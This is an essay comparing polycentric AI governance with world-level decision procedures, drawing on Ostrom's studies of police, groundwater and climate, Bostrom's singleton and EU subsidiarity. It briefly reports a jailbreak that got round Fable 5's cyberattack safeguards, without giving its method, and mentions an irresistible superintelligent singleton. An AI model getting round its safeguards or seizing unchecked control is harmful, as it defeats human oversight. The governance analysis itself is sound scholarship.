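# Polycentric governance of AI as an alternative to a single world-level decision procedure

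## What are the alternatives being compared?

Polycentric governance is rule by several formally independent decision-making centres that take each other into account and so work as a system. The idea comes from research on American cities, and political scientists later applied it to climate policy and, more recently, to artificial intelligence. In AI governance, it is an alternative to proposals for a world-level decision procedure, a single recognised way to make decisions that bind everyone on Earth on a given matter. Supporters of both approaches want collective control over advanced AI, meaning limits that hold and that people can revise through their institutions.

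### Who decides whether a model may be released

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the US government ordered the AI company on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own foreign staff, from two frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. It believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep the public model, Fable 5, from helping with cyberattacks. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, that Amazon had found the jailbreak. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

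One national government's decision thus removed a product from users worldwide, and users outside the United States had no say in it. It was still not a world-level decision, because the order bound one company within US jurisdiction and developers elsewhere could continue their work. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source rivals more time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

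People use "global" to describe at least four different kinds of common procedure for such cases, and the release of Fable 5 would have gone differently under each.

A world government would have general authority over everyone, as a national government has over the people in its territory. One of its regulators would review the release, and that regulator would answer to a world legislature and world courts.

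A single-issue world agency would have much narrower powers than a world government. It would have the final say on AI but no authority over taxes or borders. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, mention earlier calls for specialised intergovernmental agencies and for an "International Artificial Intelligence Organisation", and note that such a body could cover only part of the field, such as autonomous weapons or large-scale computing hardware. Anthropic and a developer in Shenzhen would both apply to the same agency for permission. Many objections to world government, such as that it would tax, conscript or police everyone, don't apply to an agency of this kind.

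A worldwide vote is a procedure and need not involve a standing body. It needs an aggregation rule to turn many separate preferences into one result, such as a majority of all adults or one vote per state. Voting on each new model would not be sensible, so the vote would more likely be on a standing limit, such as a ban on training above some level of capability. Somebody would still have to word the question and enforce the answer, which brings back part of the problem the vote was meant to solve.

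The broadest of the four is the singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across all of world society. Depending on its form, a singleton might forbid the release of Fable 5 or leave such decisions to local bodies, since Bostrom allows for great internal variety.

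All four have a final say that binds everyone, but they differ in how much it covers and in who or what holds it.

### What makes separate authorities a system

Under a polycentric arrangement, no single body would decide whether and how Fable 5 is released. The Commerce Department would control exports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, would require the developer to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes these duties. Other governments would set conditions for their own markets, and a cloud company could refuse to host the model. The model might be released in one country but not in another.

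The harder part of the idea is how the authorities relate to each other, and it goes back to a debate about city government. Reformers in the mid-twentieth century thought American metropolitan areas, with their hundreds of overlapping cities, counties and special districts, were disorderly, and wanted to merge each area's governments into one large unit. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) noted that one name for such a unit was "Gargantua", and questioned whether the existing arrangement was disorderly. They called a metropolitan area polycentric if it had many centres of decision that were formally independent of each other. They wrote that whether those centres really acted independently or formed an interdependent system was an empirical question in each case.

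Under their condition, which McGinnis (2016) quotes in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, the centres may take each other into account as competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". They function as a system to the extent that they do these things and their behaviour becomes coherent and predictable. A polycentric order can therefore contain a court or an arbiter that stands above the parties to a dispute, so the presence of a central institution doesn't by itself show whether an order is polycentric.

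The June episode seems to meet this condition poorly. Several centres were involved before the launch, when the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. But by Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and a British tester or a Californian regulator can hardly adjust to a decision without being told the reasons for it.

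Polycentricity requires more than fragmentation, which Cihon and colleagues define as a patchwork of international organisations that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Listing which organisations cover what is enough to establish fragmentation, but to establish polycentricity one must also check whether a move by one organisation changes what the others do. A fragmented system may therefore also be polycentric, but it need not be. For McGinnis, a system is fragmented if it has many centres with overlapping jurisdictions, and proto-polycentric if those centres also adjust to one another and keep producing new institutional forms. He calls it fully polycentric only if it also achieves an overarching order and carries out tasks efficiently at every scale. A count of AI laws or summits is therefore weak evidence of polycentricity.

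The theory took longer to distinguish polycentric order from anarchy. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article he co-wrote had seriously neglected rules. He corrected this with an idea from Michael Polanyi, the first writer he knew of to use the term, that many elements in a polycentric order adjust to each other within a general system of rules. He also gave a sharper test for telling polycentric systems from monocentric ones, based on who has the ultimate monopoly over legitimate force. A single office or decision structure has it in a monocentric system, while nobody has it in a polycentric system, where many officials hold limited powers to make, enforce and alter law.

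The world already meets the second half of that definition, because no office has a monopoly of legitimate force, but it doesn't automatically have a general system of rules. Ostrom insisted that laws never enforce themselves, and that some decision makers must be able to use sanctions against others. The cities around Los Angeles were subject to California and federal courts, but countries that disagree about a frontier model have no comparable forum. I think this is the most serious doubt about extending the idea from cities to the whole world.

 

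The line between a singleton and a polycentric order is also not sharp. If every centre followed the same few rules on AI, and those rules were strict enough and reliably enforced, the result would come close to the self-enforcing code that Bostrom counts as a singleton, even without a world-level office. It would still differ from a singleton because the rules would cover only a few matters and people could change them.

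### From trade to the environment

Scholars of international relations mostly call the present arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of international institutions that overlap on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, and it is now the standard way of describing AI governance, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of that new body. Cihon and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring at least three regimes whose interactions may cause problems. Both definitions cover only international bodies, whereas a polycentric system can include a state legislature or a company. They also leave open whether the bodies adjust to one another. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book by Matthijs Maas, describes an emerging architecture whose builders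 have different kinds of power, different incentives and no shared plans.

Centralisation comes in degrees. Cihon and colleagues define it as the extent to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue. In 2020 they placed trade near the centralised end of the range because most of it falls under the World Trade Organization's common rules, such as the duty to treat all members equally. Environmental policy is much less centralised. It has hundreds of agreements, some of them overlapping, and the UN Environment Programme cannot overrule them when they conflict. AI governance could be centralised to different degrees on different issues, with a strict common rule on one danger and no shared rules on copyright or hiring software.

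Advanced AI makes the choice pressing, but for reasons that favor different alternatives. Few companies can build frontier models, so a regulator has few to oversee, but the governments that host them get most of the power. The effects cross borders at once, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The technology also changes quickly. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* recounts how developers released the first models capable of advanced cyberattacks in 2026. By comparison, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. AI's wide reach is a reason to seek common rules, but waiting for them is risky when the technology changes this quickly.

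Writers who favour more distributed governance defend it on two grounds. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which draws on American federalism, presents it as the better design because overlapping authorities give resilience through redundancy and different societies can experiment. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) relies more on necessity, arguing that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI policy, so networked governance will probably remain. Networked governance could remain for that reason without being the better design. McGinnis recognised this and asked whether anything recommends polycentric governance of the world beyond the difficulty of building institutions at that level. He thought so, but conceded that global governance as it stands falls well short of the ideal.

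### Four tests

To choose between these arrangements one needs the same questions for all of them:

1. Does the arrangement prevent irreversible harm?
2. Can it correct its errors?
3. Does it answer to those it governs?
4. Can states reach it from where they stand now?

The first concerns damage that no later decision can undo. The June 2026 order could take effect because customers used Fable 5 through services that Anthropic could switch off. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, people would have kept using their copies despite the order. Even with a closed model, the order may have achieved little. Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws, and if that was right, the capability was still available after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

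An authority can err by permitting something dangerous or by forbidding something harmless. The Commerce Department reversed its order after eighteen days, which is fast. But NDTV Profit noted that neither side gave details of the technical changes behind the reversal, so outsiders can't tell whether the release or the order was the mistake. The second test is especially hard for a singleton. Bostrom observes that when one state adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave and its rivals can overtake it, but under a bad singleton there would be nowhere to go and no rival to overtake it.

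The third test concerns the governed, who include people far from the office that decides. Having many forums doesn't guarantee these people a voice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international collaborations on AI governance. National control doesn't guarantee people a voice in their own country either. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that by mid-October 2026 the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

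World-level procedures look worst on reachability, and even national rules can struggle with it. After the American midterm elections of 2026, Wiblin judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, which he thought would be pretty hard at present levels of concern. A world agency would need the consent of several governments with obstacles of their own. What states will accept does change, sometimes abruptly. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But an arrangement that becomes reachable only after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent that catastrophe's permanent effects.

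## What did the original research on polycentric governance find?

In the 1950s, reformers who wanted to merge America's local governments called the many governments of a metropolitan area chaotic. They expected a single government to be more efficient, reduce conflict and serve the public better. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who worked with Vincent Ostrom, spent much of her career testing claims of this kind. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), the published version of her Nobel Prize lecture, reviews that work, which began with Californian groundwater and city police and later took in fisheries, irrigation and forests around the world. The results favoured small governments for many tasks, though she never concluded that large ones were unnecessary.

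### Water and police

Ostrom's first case was a groundwater basin on the Californian coast. Its users, including water companies, city utilities and oil companies, pumped out more water than the basin could replace, and seawater was seeping in. Ostrom calls such a basin a common-pool resource, because one user's consumption leaves less for the others and users are hard to keep out. Each user gained from pumping more but shared the damage with everyone else, so standard theory predicted that they would ruin the basin unless a government took charge.

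The users instead organised themselves, meeting every month in a private water association. They fought in court over who was to blame, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. Researchers who studied other parts of California's water industry in the 1960s also found public and private agencies organising water productively at several scales, without a clear hierarchy. These were case studies, without the measured comparisons of the later police work. The users also had help that is missing between countries, because the state's courts and legislature could bind everyone who pumped from the basin, even though it had no single manager.

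Policing allowed a harder test, because researchers could compare large and small departments doing the same job. National commissions had repeatedly recommended abolishing most of the country's smaller police departments. To test that advice, Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing*, 1977) looked for neighbourhoods with similar housing, incomes, ages and racial make-up but police departments of very different sizes. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether and how quickly the police had helped them, and how honest and fair they thought the police were. The researchers preferred these answers to official crime figures because departments record crime in different ways and may change how they record it when they are judged on the figures.

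The first comparison began in Indianapolis in 1970. It paired three small independent cities with closely matched neighbouring areas that the Indianapolis police covered. All six places were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. The small cities had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 officers each, while Indianapolis had over 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. The large department did no better on any measure. People in its neighbourhoods reported more crime against them, less help, slower responses and less follow-up, and they were less likely to call their police outstanding.

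The small cities spent $12.76 per person on policing, and Whitaker and colleagues estimated that Indianapolis spent $10.72 per person in the three matched neighbourhoods. People in the small cities paid more and got more, so these figures can't show which kind of department was more efficient.

Colleagues repeated the design in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and Nashville, Tennessee, and found similar results on service. They also ruled out the suspicion that small departments were rated better because they were more lenient with local people, since residents of matched areas reported almost the same rate of police stops. In Chicago, the researchers compared two poor, black villages with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. The Chicago police spent about 14 times as much per person, yet city residents were no more likely to report good experiences and gave the police somewhat worse ratings.

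The 1972 study of St. Louis made a finer comparison, covering 44 neighbourhoods and departments of three sizes. For each department size, the table gives the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average on selected measures used by Whitaker and colleagues.

| Measure | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24 neighbourhoods) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 neighbourhoods) |
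|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents whom police had helped | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| More who said police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More who rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| More who strongly agreed police are honest | 56% | 58% | 9% |
| Fewer who knew someone police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

The large departments came last by a wide margin on three of these six measures, all three of them residents' opinions of their police. The smallest departments, with ten or fewer officers, had low crime and low costs but did poorly on speed and help. Medium-sized departments, which still had fewer than 80 officers, had the best record overall. Policing also cost more in neighbourhoods served by large departments, at $19.29 to $52.17 per person, compared with $7.20 to $20.56 for the smallest.

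The next study examined how all the police departments in each of 80 metropolitan areas worked together. According to Ostrom's lecture, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, although the reformers had expected several forces to cover the same streets. The most efficient departments in areas with many producers also got more output from given resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

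The pattern reversed for radio communication and laboratory analysis of evidence, which one police department provides to another. These services were more efficient where only a few producers handled them. Ostrom concluded that a mixture of large and small producers could get economies of scale where they existed and avoid the disadvantages of size elsewhere. Patrol depends on knowing a neighbourhood, while a laboratory needs expensive equipment and can test samples from anywhere. The research therefore doesn't support a general preference for small or large producers. The same could be true in AI governance, where testing a model for dangerous capabilities is more like laboratory work than patrol.

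The efficiency results are the least certain of these findings. Parks and Ostrom ranked departments by what they produced per dollar, counting patrols on the street and the share of crimes solved. The National Institute of Justice's *Understanding Police Agency Performance* (1984) calls this a preliminary analysis and says only that areas with more departments may have more efficient ones. Ostrom and Parks had earlier reanalyzed a national survey, and their results mostly went against consolidation. But they also found some support for the reformers, since areas with a smaller absolute number of jurisdictions tended to spend less for the same service. Size may also matter less among departments that are already large. *Effects of Police Agency Size on the Use of Police Employees* (1983) re-examined related findings by the same team with data on large agencies, and the relationships between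 size and staffing no longer appeared to hold.

Another limit of the surveys matters more for AI. People answered questions about their own police, so the surveys could show whether a small department served its residents well. They weren't designed to show whether it pushed crime into the next town, and a department that did so could still get excellent ratings from its own residents.

### Why did small departments do well?

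Ostrom's lecture gives three reasons why having many local governments could improve services. Small and medium-sized cities can monitor performance and costs better than large ones. People who dislike their services can move to another city, which economists call voting with one's feet. And a small city can buy a service from a larger producer and change the contract if it is unhappy, which a neighbourhood inside a big city can't do. Buying services this way also lets a city with 20 officers do without its own crime laboratory.

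Whitaker and colleagues also hypothesized that small police departments put more of their people on patrol, so officers met residents more often and learned what they wanted. They suggested that information passed through fewer layers of hierarchy in these departments, and that residents could reach the people in charge through local politics. They planned to test these hypotheses by observing patrol officers at work in more than twenty departments.

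The later evidence was mixed. In a chapter of the National Institute of Justice volume, Stephen Mastrofski tested whether officers with a permanent small beat adopted a more service-minded style. Beat size made little difference, except perhaps in neighbourhoods with little violence, so closeness to residents may explain less than its supporters hoped. But Roger Parks found in the same volume that residents' impressions of police speed were related to objective measures of it, which makes it harder to dismiss the original surveys as mere opinion.

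### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

None of this explains why people who share a resource would ever restrain themselves. Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker built an experiment to find out. Eight people each received a stock of tokens and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool. A player who put *x* tokens into the pool, when the whole group had put in *X*, earned:

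*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x* / *X*) × *F*(*X*)

*e* is the player's stock of tokens, *w* is the fixed return on each token in the safe investment, and *F*(*X*) is the total yield of the pool, which the players shared in proportion to what they put in. As players put in more tokens, the yield rises at first and then falls, like the total catch when too many boats work the same fishery.

A player who puts an extra token in the pool gets a larger share, but the crowding it causes hurts all eight players. If everyone reasons selfishly, each is predicted to put in 8 tokens, 64 in total. The group would earn considerably more with a total of 36. When players could not talk and saw only the group's total, they put in more than 64 and earned less than predicted.

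The researchers then let the players talk face to face between rounds. The players worked out a joint plan, often kept to it, and earned much more. Game theorists call this kind of communication "cheap talk", and in theory it should have changed nothing, because nobody could enforce a promise and the selfish choice was still the profitable one. The players still couldn't see who had cheated, but when the total came out too high, they scolded the unknown culprits at the next meeting.

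Punishment had mixed results. In another version, players who could not talk could pay a fee to fine someone else, and they did so far more often than theory predicted. The fines reduced overuse, but they were so frequent that their cost outweighed the gain, and some looked like revenge on players who had cooperated. The groups that did best could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines. They earned 90 percent of the maximum possible after deducting the fines.

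Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in Colombian villages with people who lived off local forests. In five villages, the players could talk after the opening rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed a limit at the ideal level of use, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a fine for exceeding it. Villagers under this weakly enforced limit took more from the forest than those who could talk. The result should worry anyone who wants a treaty on AI. It should also worry anyone who relies on voluntary promises, because talking worked among a handful of neighbours who would meet again the next day.

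### Rules that lasted

To find out what worked outside the laboratory, Ostrom's group read more than 500 case studies of shared resources. Most lacked enough detail to use. The group coded the rest, which covered 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Ostrom hoped to find particular rules that successful groups had in common, but eventually gave up. The cases contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do with it, and the rules associated with success varied from place to place.

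She found more regularity in the general features of systems that had lasted, which she called design principles. In the updated version that her lecture presents, they are:

1. Users know who belongs to the group and where the resource begins and ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
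4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Sanctions start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules (graduated sanctions).
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers, one inside another (nested enterprises).

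Graduated sanctions differ from the "grim trigger", a common answer to cheating in game theory, under which a single violation ends cooperation for good. The group found no case of anyone using the grim trigger. A mild first penalty allows for honest mistakes and keeps the offender in the community, while the threat of harsher penalties still deters. But a mild first penalty only makes sense if the community can survive the first violation.

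Nested enterprises are the principle closest to polycentric governance. A group of farmers can share out the water in one canal by themselves, but they can't decide how much reaches the canal from a river that other groups also use. For that they need an organisation that covers the river but leaves the canal to them. The principle therefore supports larger institutions as well as local ones, and it gives no reason to stop at a national border if the resource crosses it.

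Later researchers have mostly confirmed Ostrom's list of principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that applied the principles, and about two-thirds of the studies found that lasting systems had most of them and failed systems did not. Critics mostly objected that the principles were too rigid, since some successful systems were more flexible than a strict reading allowed. The principles describe what long-lived systems tend to have, not steps that produce success. Ostrom later thought "best practices" might have been a better name.

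### From villages to the climate

In 2009 Ostrom applied this reasoning to climate change. *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, a paper for the World Bank, argued that policies made only at the global scale would not win enough trust from citizens and firms. Ostrom made the case at greater length in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010).

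Ostrom was arguing against the same theory that had predicted disaster for the groundwater basin. According to that theory, nobody would cut emissions voluntarily, since everyone enjoys a stable climate whether or not they help protect it, and so the world needed an enforceable treaty before anything else could happen. Ostrom replied that the theory had already failed for many small and medium-sized groups. She also denied that the benefits of cutting emissions were only global. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill and less traffic cleans a city's air, so people have reasons to act even if the rest of the world does nothing. A treaty would take a long time to negotiate, and waiting for it would raise the risk for everyone. Once governments had signed it, they would still need cities, firms and households to carry it out.

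The argument is weakest in moving from villages to the planet. Ostrom's own laboratory work had shown that people cooperate more when they can talk to everyone involved, know each other's reputations and can see that their contribution makes a difference. Billions of people who burn fuel meet none of these conditions, and one city's cuts make no visible difference to the climate. Ostrom accepted that the global commons was far larger than anything she had studied. She proposed building trust in small and medium-sized groups and linking them through networks that share information. Her argument also relied heavily on the local benefits of cutting emissions, which gave a city a reason to act that didn't depend on trust in anyone else.

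Ostrom pointed to efforts already under way. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below their 1990 level. Ten states in the north-east and mid-Atlantic had formed the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which capped carbon dioxide from power plants and auctioned permits to emit it. The states planned to cut these emissions by 10 percent by 2018 and spent the auction proceeds on clean energy. The European Union had a larger market for about 12,000 industrial plants, where a plant that emitted less than its allowance could sell the remainder to one that emitted more.

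These examples showed plenty of activity but gave much less evidence of results. The mayors had only made a pledge. Ostrom credited the ten-state scheme with lower emissions in every member state, but it had held only eight auctions, and the recession of those years would have reduced emissions anyway. For the European market, she cited a 2 percent fall in carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2005, but trading only began in 2005, so the market can't have caused most of that fall.

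### The problems she conceded

Ostrom listed five problems that critics had found in efforts of this kind, and accepted that they were real.

Leakage comes in two forms. A factory may move from a place with strict rules to one with lax rules and emit just as much there. Leakage can also happen through prices, as when protecting one forest makes timber scarcer and gives people elsewhere a reason to cut down another. It is also one of the main worries about AI rules that cover only some countries.

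Inconsistent policies are a related problem. A company's cleaner technology may fit the rules in only a few regions, and that market may be too small to justify the investment.

Certification was poor because carbon credits had created a sudden demand for people to check whether projects cut emissions. Ostrom cited a review of 93 randomly chosen projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting emission cuts in developing countries. In most cases the consultants who approved the credits lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, ignored instructions and spent only a few hours on each project.

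Her example of gaming came from the same scheme. Factories that make a refrigerant gas also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the scheme, a factory could earn credits for capturing and destroying HFC-23 and sell them to buyers who needed to meet emission targets. By 2007 these projects supplied almost 30 percent of all the credits in the market. The scheme measured the destruction correctly, but factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more HFC-23 so that they could be paid to destroy it. Ostrom thought some firms appeared to have done this.

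Elinor Ostrom seemed most worried about free riding. Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions and had no policy to reduce them, while others bore the cost of cuts.

Not all five threats come from the lack of a central authority. The Clean Development Mechanism was created under a global treaty, so the HFC-23 case and the careless certification count against a world-level scheme at least as much as against local ones. Ostrom noted that some of the same threats would exist under any worldwide system, and that reluctant participants would try to free ride on a treaty too. A rule that covered everyone would prevent leakage, however, because emitters would have nowhere to move.

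Ostrom wanted world-level rules for the climate, which readers who cite her against such rules tend to miss. She called global efforts "a necessary part of the long-term solution" in her 2010 article, and wrote in the abstract of *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions* (2010) that building a global regime was a necessity. She objected to relying on a treaty alone and doing nothing until it arrived. In her view, local action would start the work and put pressure on international bodies to do their part.

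### How the climate forecast turned out

Ostrom made two predictions. A polycentric system for the climate was emerging and would grow, and the cuts it produced would add up.

Her first prediction came true. *Governing Climate Change* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) brought together specialists for what it describes as the first systematic test of polycentric thinking about the climate. The specialists found cities, companies, charities and states acting at many scales, often in response to each other. States started about a third of the cross-border climate initiatives, either alone or through international organisations. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, 900 American businesses and 300 mayors declared they would stick to it. Ideas also spread as Ostrom had hoped. Emissions trading, for example, started as an experiment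 inside a couple of large oil companies and became one of the most popular tools of national and European policy.

The evidence for the second prediction was much weaker. Jordan and colleagues concluded that local action had not yet led to deep emissions cuts across whole economies, and greenhouse gases were still accumulating in the atmosphere. Many experiments were symbolic. Only a minority of city networks set targets much more ambitious than those of governments, and some initiatives were relabelled old projects. About 40 percent of the public-private partnerships from a 2002 UN summit on sustainable development eventually failed. Activity was concentrated in richer countries and depended on a few leaders, so a system with many centres could still be fragile.

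Ostrom had expected participants to organise their own monitoring, as farmers and fishers did, but this mostly didn't happen. Most of the cross-border city networks had few or no arrangements for monitoring their members, and the few evaluations of such initiatives mostly predicted what they would achieve. Without monitoring, participants have less reason to trust one another, and nobody can tell which experiments are worth copying, which removes much of the benefit of running many. The lack of monitoring also makes conclusions about polycentric climate governance less certain, since some of its effects may have gone unrecorded.

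Cost probably explains part of the shortfall. Jouni Paavola, in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), noted early signs that voluntary schemes do best at emissions cuts that save money, or may even be limited to them. He cited an estimate that about a third of the cuts needed by 2030 would pay for themselves. If voluntary action is limited to those, governments would have to compel or pay for the other two-thirds. Local benefits can start the process, as Ostrom said, but they are not enough to motivate all the cuts needed.

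The world-level approach to climate change has not clearly done better. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries, which together were to cut emissions to 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. In 2008 emissions in Germany, Britain and Sweden were 10 to 20 percent below 1990 levels, but Spain's were 42.3 percent above and Portugal's 32.2 percent above. Many former communist countries had very large reductions because their industries had collapsed. Brazil, India and China, which had no targets, increased their carbon dioxide emissions by 60 to 110 percent between 1990 and 2004. Paavola blamed narrow participation, weak targets and poor compliance.

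The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Because many of those chemicals also warm the planet, the treaty cut greenhouse gases about four times as much as Kyoto did, almost by accident. It involved fewer parties, and its cuts were cheaper. This suggests that the choice between a treaty and local action matters less than how many people must change their behaviour and what it costs them.

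The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved closer to Ostrom's model. It sets common temperature goals, but each country chooses its own contribution and is not bound by international law to meet it. Jordan and colleagues found that overarching rules of this kind are central to climate governance but that few are enforceable. They wrote before the agreement's first five-yearly review in 2023, so their judgement covers only its earliest years. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists six advantages of polycentric governance, including competition, learning from experiments and resilience. However, it compares polycentric governance with national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre, not with a treaty that states enforce.

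### Which of the conditions does frontier AI meet?

In the successful cases Ostrom studied, users knew who the other users were and could see roughly what they did. They expected to deal with each other for years, and a mistake rarely destroyed the resource. In her experiments, strangers who could not communicate overused the resource nearly as much as the pessimistic theory predicted. The climate meets few of the conditions found in the successful cases. Frontier AI meets more of them, though less fully than a village irrigation system does.

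Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the one that users be known. The leaders of the few companies that can build frontier models could all meet in one room, which is impossible for everyone who burns fuel. But this is much less true of the people who use the models. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, so the group that has to restrain itself no longer has a defined membership.

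Conduct is harder to observe in AI development. Farmers can see a neighbour's open sluice, and well owners can measure the water level, but companies train models on their own premises, and outsiders can miss what a finished model can do even when they have access to it. Fable 5's testers, for instance, did not find every way round its safeguards before its release. The laboratory players managed with knowledge of the group's total alone, but they could tell from it at once when somebody had cheated, and AI governance has no equivalent measure.

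The companies and governments involved do deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build reputations and return favours. But cooperation that rests on future rewards depends on how much they value future dealings. A farmer who cheats this year will need the neighbours next year, whereas a company or state that expects a permanent advantage from getting ahead has less to fear from its rivals' anger. Cooperation weakens as that expectation grows.

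Ostrom's cases depended on errors being tolerable, though this condition is not on her lists. Many groups tried to govern a shared resource and failed, and their failures helped her work out what the successful ones had done differently. A badly run police department could copy a better one, and a fisher who broke the rules could pay a small fine and stay in the group. Much of AI policy allows for this kind of learning, because a government can amend a bad reporting rule or withdraw a chatbot from schools. But a government can't recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it, and a small first fine wouldn't help by then.

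## Which decisions belong at which level of government?

In her police research, Ostrom found that small departments patrol well and that a few large laboratories analyse evidence more efficiently, but these findings don't provide a general rule for dividing up other tasks. The best-known candidate is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. It matters most under federalism, where a constitution divides powers between a central government and member governments that each have their own authority. Under this principle, some decisions about AI belong with schools, and others belong at a level where no government exists.

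### From Catholic teaching to European law

Pope Pius XI wrote the best-known statement of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), a letter on the social order. He thought that guilds and similar associations had decayed, leaving little between individuals and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the work it had taken over from them. He called it an injustice to give a higher association "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do", and said the higher body should help its members and "never destroy and absorb them".

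Pius expected a state that left lesser matters to others to act more powerfully on matters that only it could handle, so his principle is not a case for weak central government. Just before stating it, he conceded that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond the reach of small associations. Subsidiarity can therefore support moving a task to a higher level of government as well as to a lower one. The Jesuit Social Research Institute, in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, objects that Americans have wrongly invoked subsidiarity to support giving federal welfare money to the states as block grants.

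AI can move a task to a higher level of government even if nobody's values have changed. For example, a town can judge whether a chatbot suits its schools, but it can't test whether the model behind the chatbot could help with cyberattacks.

The European Union turned the principle into a legal test. Under Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the Union has only the powers that its member states confer on it. Where it shares a power with them, it may act only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim at national, regional or local level and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. A task that the states do badly therefore stays with them if the Union would do no better. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the principle both protects the states' ability to act and authorises the Union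 to step in.

A protocol to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* gives national parliaments eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion that a draft law breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter on police and criminal justice matters, the proposer must review the draft. The EUR-Lex glossary outlines this procedure.

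This warning is called a "yellow card". The Commission, which proposes most EU laws, can still keep the draft, amend it or withdraw it, as long as it gives reasons. Parliaments reached the threshold three times in the procedure's first decade. The Commission withdrew a 2012 proposal on the right to strike, but denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It kept its proposals for a European prosecutor and for new rules on workers whose employers send them abroad.

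### Who decides that a lower level has failed?

A central authority gains power if it judges lower levels of government unable to handle a decision, and the lower levels keep power if they judge themselves able, even when their mistakes harm their neighbours. The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal surveyed theories of subsidiarity in 1998 and found that its defenders start from quite different ideas of what a political order is for. These ideas lead to different divisions of power, including the power to apply subsidiarity.

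The legal scholar Gareth Davies criticised the European version more directly in 2006, arguing that Article 5 takes the Union's aim as given and compares only how well each level would achieve it. If the aim is a uniform market, no member state can achieve it alone, so the Union passes the test easily. Nobody has to show that the aim is worth the loss of national choice.

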